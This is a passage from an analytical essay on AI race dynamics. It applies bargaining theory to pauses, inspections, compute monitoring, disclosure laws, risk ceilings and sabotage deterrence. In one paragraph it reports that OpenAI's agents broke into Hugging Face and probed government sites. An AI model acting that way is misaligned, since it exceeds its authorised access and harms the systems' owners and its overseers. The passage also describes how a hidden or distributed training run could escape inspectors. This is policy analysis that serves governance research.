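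Rivalry between states is closer to Fearon's original case. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon argues that the promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect AI to make such fears worse, because it could shift power very quickly and is harder to count than planes or missiles. As a result, two governments could each believe they were ahead.

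Rendall and his co-authors also report reasons for doubt. Fearon himself has argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, which would limit how far power could shift. Others think advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments. In a race to build advanced AI, that help would matter only if it came early enough.

Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states in a stag hunt would fail to cooperate, since they could talk to each other. AI executives have talked, and several say they would slow down if the others did. If Fearon is right, their failure to slow down suggests that they doubt each other's sincerity or expect someone to break the deal.

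### Hidden investment and the inspection dilemma

In the examples so far, A can foresee that B will grow stronger. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment that a state chooses to make. If its rivals could see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war would deter the state from making it. When they can't, the state may be tempted to finish in secret and present them with the result. Knowing this, a rival may attack without conclusive evidence of the investment.

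Suppose A thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that B has a secret programme, which would eventually do A 100 units of harm. A can destroy any such programme by attacking, but the attack would do A 20 units of harm. Waiting has an expected harm of 25, so A attacks, and three times out of four there is nothing to destroy. If the attack would work only half the time, it would prevent 12.5 units of harm on average, less than the 20 it would cause, and A would hold back. Better means of attack can therefore put rivals that have no secret programme in more danger. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that inspectors never found.

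A company that suspects its rival of secret training is more likely to resume its own training than to attack. But resuming would end the pause, even if the suspicion were false.

Inspection could remove the suspicion, but it can also make the inspected state less secure. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to assure others that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. They consider this tradeoff the main reason rivals so rarely agree to limit arms. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that information collected to check compliance can also reveal other capabilities, or targets to attack.

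Japan faced a version of this dilemma before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were confident of winning and made no real concessions. Japan's leaders knew their army was much better than the Russians believed, but according to Fearon they couldn't prove it without explaining how they planned to win, which would have made winning harder.

Inspections to verify a pause can reveal an AI developer's training methods to its rivals. Suppose a pause is worth 10 to a developer, and inspectors need at least a one in three chance of catching a breach in time to deter it. In this example, counting chips gives away secrets worth only 1, but it catches one breach in five, which is too few to deter breaches. Reading the training code catches half of all breaches, but it gives away secrets worth 12, which is more than the developer gains from the pause. An inspector who read the code and told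 rivals only whether the developer had complied might still catch half of all breaches while giving away secrets worth 4, and the pause could then work.

Both sides have to trust such an inspector. The developer has to trust the inspector to keep its secrets, and the rival has to believe the inspector's verdict without seeing the evidence.

### The promises of 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

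A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may lose its place without making anyone safer. But the old promise was meant for times when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic could rewrite it before such a time came. The new condition is also hard to apply when progress is hidden, because Anthropic can't be sure how large its lead is and its rivals can't check whether it has judged that lead honestly.

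In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that the company also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until 28 August. In September, after further incidents with its agents, OpenAI began a broader pause. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

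These pauses are evidence that a leading developer will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals, but they are weaker evidence that it would keep an agreement to slow down. OpenAI was responding to failures in its own systems, so it had reasons to stop regardless of what other developers did, and it decided for itself when to resume.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, posted "Dario is right."

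Neither company promised to go more slowly. Evaluators can show how fast a company is moving, but the company is still free to speed up. Musk's post committed xAI to nothing. In Fearon's bargaining model, an announcement that requires no sacrifice doesn't change a rival's demands, because a state would make whichever announcement served it best. In July 1914, a German minister predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg," dismissing Russian warnings before they came.

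Not every leading company agreed that the industry needed to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. An agreement to slow down could still hold without Meta while Meta was behind, but the other companies would have reason to leave if Meta caught up.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord has four layers of safety controls and audits but no penalties and no limit on speed, and it leaves the incentive to speed up intact. The accord has no legal force, though NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding".

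Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that states also tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. This would help each state judge whether the other was close to something dangerous, and could prepare the way for inspections.

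| Promise | What it covers | Who can check | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's former pause pledge | Development without adequate safeguards | Mainly Anthropic | None beyond criticism |
| OpenAI's pauses | Some training and use of its best models | Mainly OpenAI | None announced |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Access for outsiders | The evaluators | Loss of credibility |
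| White House Accord | Safety controls and audits | Auditors | None |
| US–China dialogue | Talks and reports of incidents | Each government | Diplomatic friction |

None of these promises would stop a developer from going faster than its rivals expected. But the evaluators and auditors could make a later agreement on speed easier to check if they had access before developers had much to hide.

### Evaluators and disclosure laws

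An embedded evaluator can determine whether a developer has stopped training, which is what rivals most need to know. At Anthropic, for example, METR learned when the company had finished training its unreleased models, although Anthropic could redact METR's report.

A company that can redact the evaluators' reports or end their access can hide a breach. Two developers could reduce this risk by agreeing on a few facts that evaluators must publish every month, such as whether any training run exceeded a certain size. They could also agree to treat a missing report as a breach. A company would then gain little by sending the evaluators away, though it might still try to hide a training run from them.

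Laws can require disclosure from companies that would never invite an evaluator. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The state can keep the summaries confidential, which protects trade secrets but means rivals learn nothing from them directly.

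A developer that reports quarterly could build, use and announce a model like Mythos Preview between two reports, since that model was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small compared with what a lead could be worth. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adds similar duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

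The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 computing operations in training. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. But the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that an American company keeps internal.

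All three sets of rules are about risk rather than speed. A government could learn from reports made under them that a company had a dangerous internal model, and then decide whether to act. Rivals could hold back in response to these reports only if the government also told them something about what it had learned.

### Monitoring computing power

Inspectors can count chips and visit data centres without reading a developer's code, so many proposals start with computing hardware. *The Closing Window* describes a system that would limit training compute, concentrate chips in fewer places, restrict research, and verify compliance internationally. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan describes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, would have the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and pause development in 2035. Each would declare its computing power, and training would take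 place only in data centres that inspectors had audited.

A limit on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. Gundlach and colleagues assume that better algorithms make the same computing power 2.8 times as effective each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit would achieve after two years what once required almost eight times as much computing power. To keep the limit equally strict, an agreement would have to lower it every year or restrict research as well.

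Research is harder to inspect than a building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check compliance with limits on AI research, particularly within countries that sign an agreement. It suggests that the agreement might also need to ban research that would undermine inspections, such as methods for training one model across many scattered sites, which would let a developer do without the large data centres that inspectors watch.

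Even perfect chip counts would not make an agreement permanent. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds the cost of monitoring to a model of the race between a leader and a follower. Each country will pay no more for monitoring than it gains from the pause. Inspectors have to work faster as the pause goes on, so the necessary monitoring eventually costs more than the pause is worth.

| Conditions | How long the pause can last |
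|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

In the main example, the pause can last until the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Plan A calls for a pause of five years, longer than any of these examples allows. Gan's figures rest on assumed payoffs, so they don't show that Plan A would fail. They may also overstate how long a pause can last, because they include the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspections reveal. They also assume that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time also shrank as computing power grew, the pause might have to end sooner. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout.

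A country can also leave an agreement openly. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 between the United States and the Soviet Union as perhaps the closest precedent, because of its detailed technical rules and inspections. Russia later suspended its participation in a successor treaty, accusing the United States of breaking it. Extensive verification had not settled the dispute over who was complying.

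Changes of government often threaten agreements, since new leaders may not feel bound by old promises. But according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman argues that the uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can also make arms control between enemies possible.

### Limits on risk and delay

A government could set a ceiling on risk instead of limiting computing power. The AI Futures Project has suggested allowing each company to incur at most a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. Governments also worry about delay, because a foreign rival could overtake companies that slow down too much. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a government could promise both a ceiling on risk and a limit on delay.

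In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, and the government allows at most 12 months of delay. Without further safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Even if the developer used all its computing power for that research, it would need 17.2 months to reduce the danger enough. It can therefore meet the ceiling within the 30 months available only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less productive, the government has to break one of its promises.

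Gan also describes a way to keep both. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows the path it would have taken at full speed. Because its computing power has quadrupled during that year, it can do this with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At that level, the plan would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent.

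Customers would get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the developer could keep both promises with a shorter learning period of 7.5 months. Customers would then lose about half the value of the services they would have received over two years, or about 4 per cent over five years.

Nobody knows how productive safety research is, and an assessor can't measure a monthly risk of catastrophe as an inspector counts chips. A company and its assessor could disagree about the risk without either being dishonest. Other rules are easier to check, but some of them backfire if safety research turns out to achieve nothing:

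| Rule | What an inspector must see | Change in the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | How the developer uses its compute | Up 5.4 points |
| Researchers may use only older models | Which models they use | Up 16.8 points |
| A one-year pause at the start | That no compute trains or improves models | Down 4.7 points |

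The first two rules keep developers at dangerous levels of capability for longer. The early pause helps because computing power keeps growing while the developer waits at a fairly safe level, so the developer then passes through the dangerous levels faster. In this scenario, a one-year pause that began after about month 13 would increase the risk. Gan also assumes that a faster advance does not make each new step more dangerous. If it does, the rush after a pause could cancel the pause's benefit.

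In the scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a monthly ceiling that applies only in the leading country lowers the risk from that country's own development but raises the risk for the world, because it slows the leader late in the race, when the follower can draw level with very capable models.

The deadline also makes the ceiling less believable. If safety research is only half as productive as expected, staying under the ceiling uses up 25 months of the country's lead, twice the delay the government promised to allow. A company that expected the government to lift the ceiling in that case would have less reason to prepare for it.

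### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader would struggle to pay a laggard to stay out of the race, because neither can be held to the deal. Suppose racing is worth 4 to the laggard, and the leader offers it 1 a year to stay out. After three years, the laggard will be too far behind to catch up, and the leader will have no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects only 3 in all, so it refuses. A single payment of 4 fails too, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

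Stafford and Trager argue that sharing knowledge can sustain an agreement to slow down when payment cannot. Each discovery the leader shares keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the sharing stops. This gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its promise, and the laggard gets the benefits of research without paying for it or repeating the leader's mistakes. In a simple version, the leader would share all its research up to a certain date.

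Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. A leader could hold back a discovery, but the laggard would probably notice if the leader used it in a product. This protection is weaker for AI companies that use their best models mainly for their own research, since they can benefit from a discovery for months before it appears in a product.

Whether a leader and a laggard can agree to slow down depends partly on the size of the gap between them, because the gap determines what each can threaten. When the rewards of winning are high, a laggard that is far behind can't force the leader to offer enough for a deal, and one that is very close would rather try to win. Companies may therefore have to make a pact at a particular stage of the race, without knowing exactly how large the gap is.

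The main historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear help to states that renounce nuclear weapons. Stafford and Trager count about 40 countries that could build such weapons and only nine that have. They acknowledge that alliances also discouraged states from building them, and that some critics blame civilian assistance for spreading weapons technology.

That criticism applies more strongly to AI. Reactors and bombs use related knowledge, but the treaty could still partly separate them, whereas a better training method may improve a medical model and a dangerous one equally. Methods for testing and containing models are safer to share, though a developer that is behind might not give up the race to get them. A pact that keeps two developers close in capability could also encourage them to cut back on safety if it broke down.

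### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence instead of trust. It argues that a state close to dominating other states through AI should expect them to sabotage its project, with methods ranging from cyberattacks on training runs to physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every state expects sabotage, none has much to gain from trying for dominance.

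Unlike an agreement, the threat of sabotage does not require anyone to keep a promise of restraint. A state only has to believe that its rivals could find and damage its project in time. Suppose a secret project brings a gain of 3 if it succeeds and a loss of 2 if rivals destroy it. It stops being worthwhile when the chance of destruction is above 60 per cent.

Hidden progress makes it hard to judge whether a threat to destroy a rival's data centres would work. A large data centre is easy to find, but a new training method can be hidden and would survive the building's destruction. A state that spread its training across many sites would also be harder to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that advances in technology can make deterrence temporary, so the threat might fail just as AI became powerful enough to matter most.

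Sabotage also carries the danger that Debs and Monteiro describe, that a state may act against a project that doesn't exist or isn't what it seems. The target could mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, especially if the data centres attacked also served its armed forces. Companies can't lawfully threaten each other with sabotage, so the threat could restrain them only through their governments.

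Keeping the sabotage secret would reduce the risk of retaliation, but Rendall and his co-authors warn that a state might then enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it. Its rival would know how weak it was but could not say so without revealing the attack.
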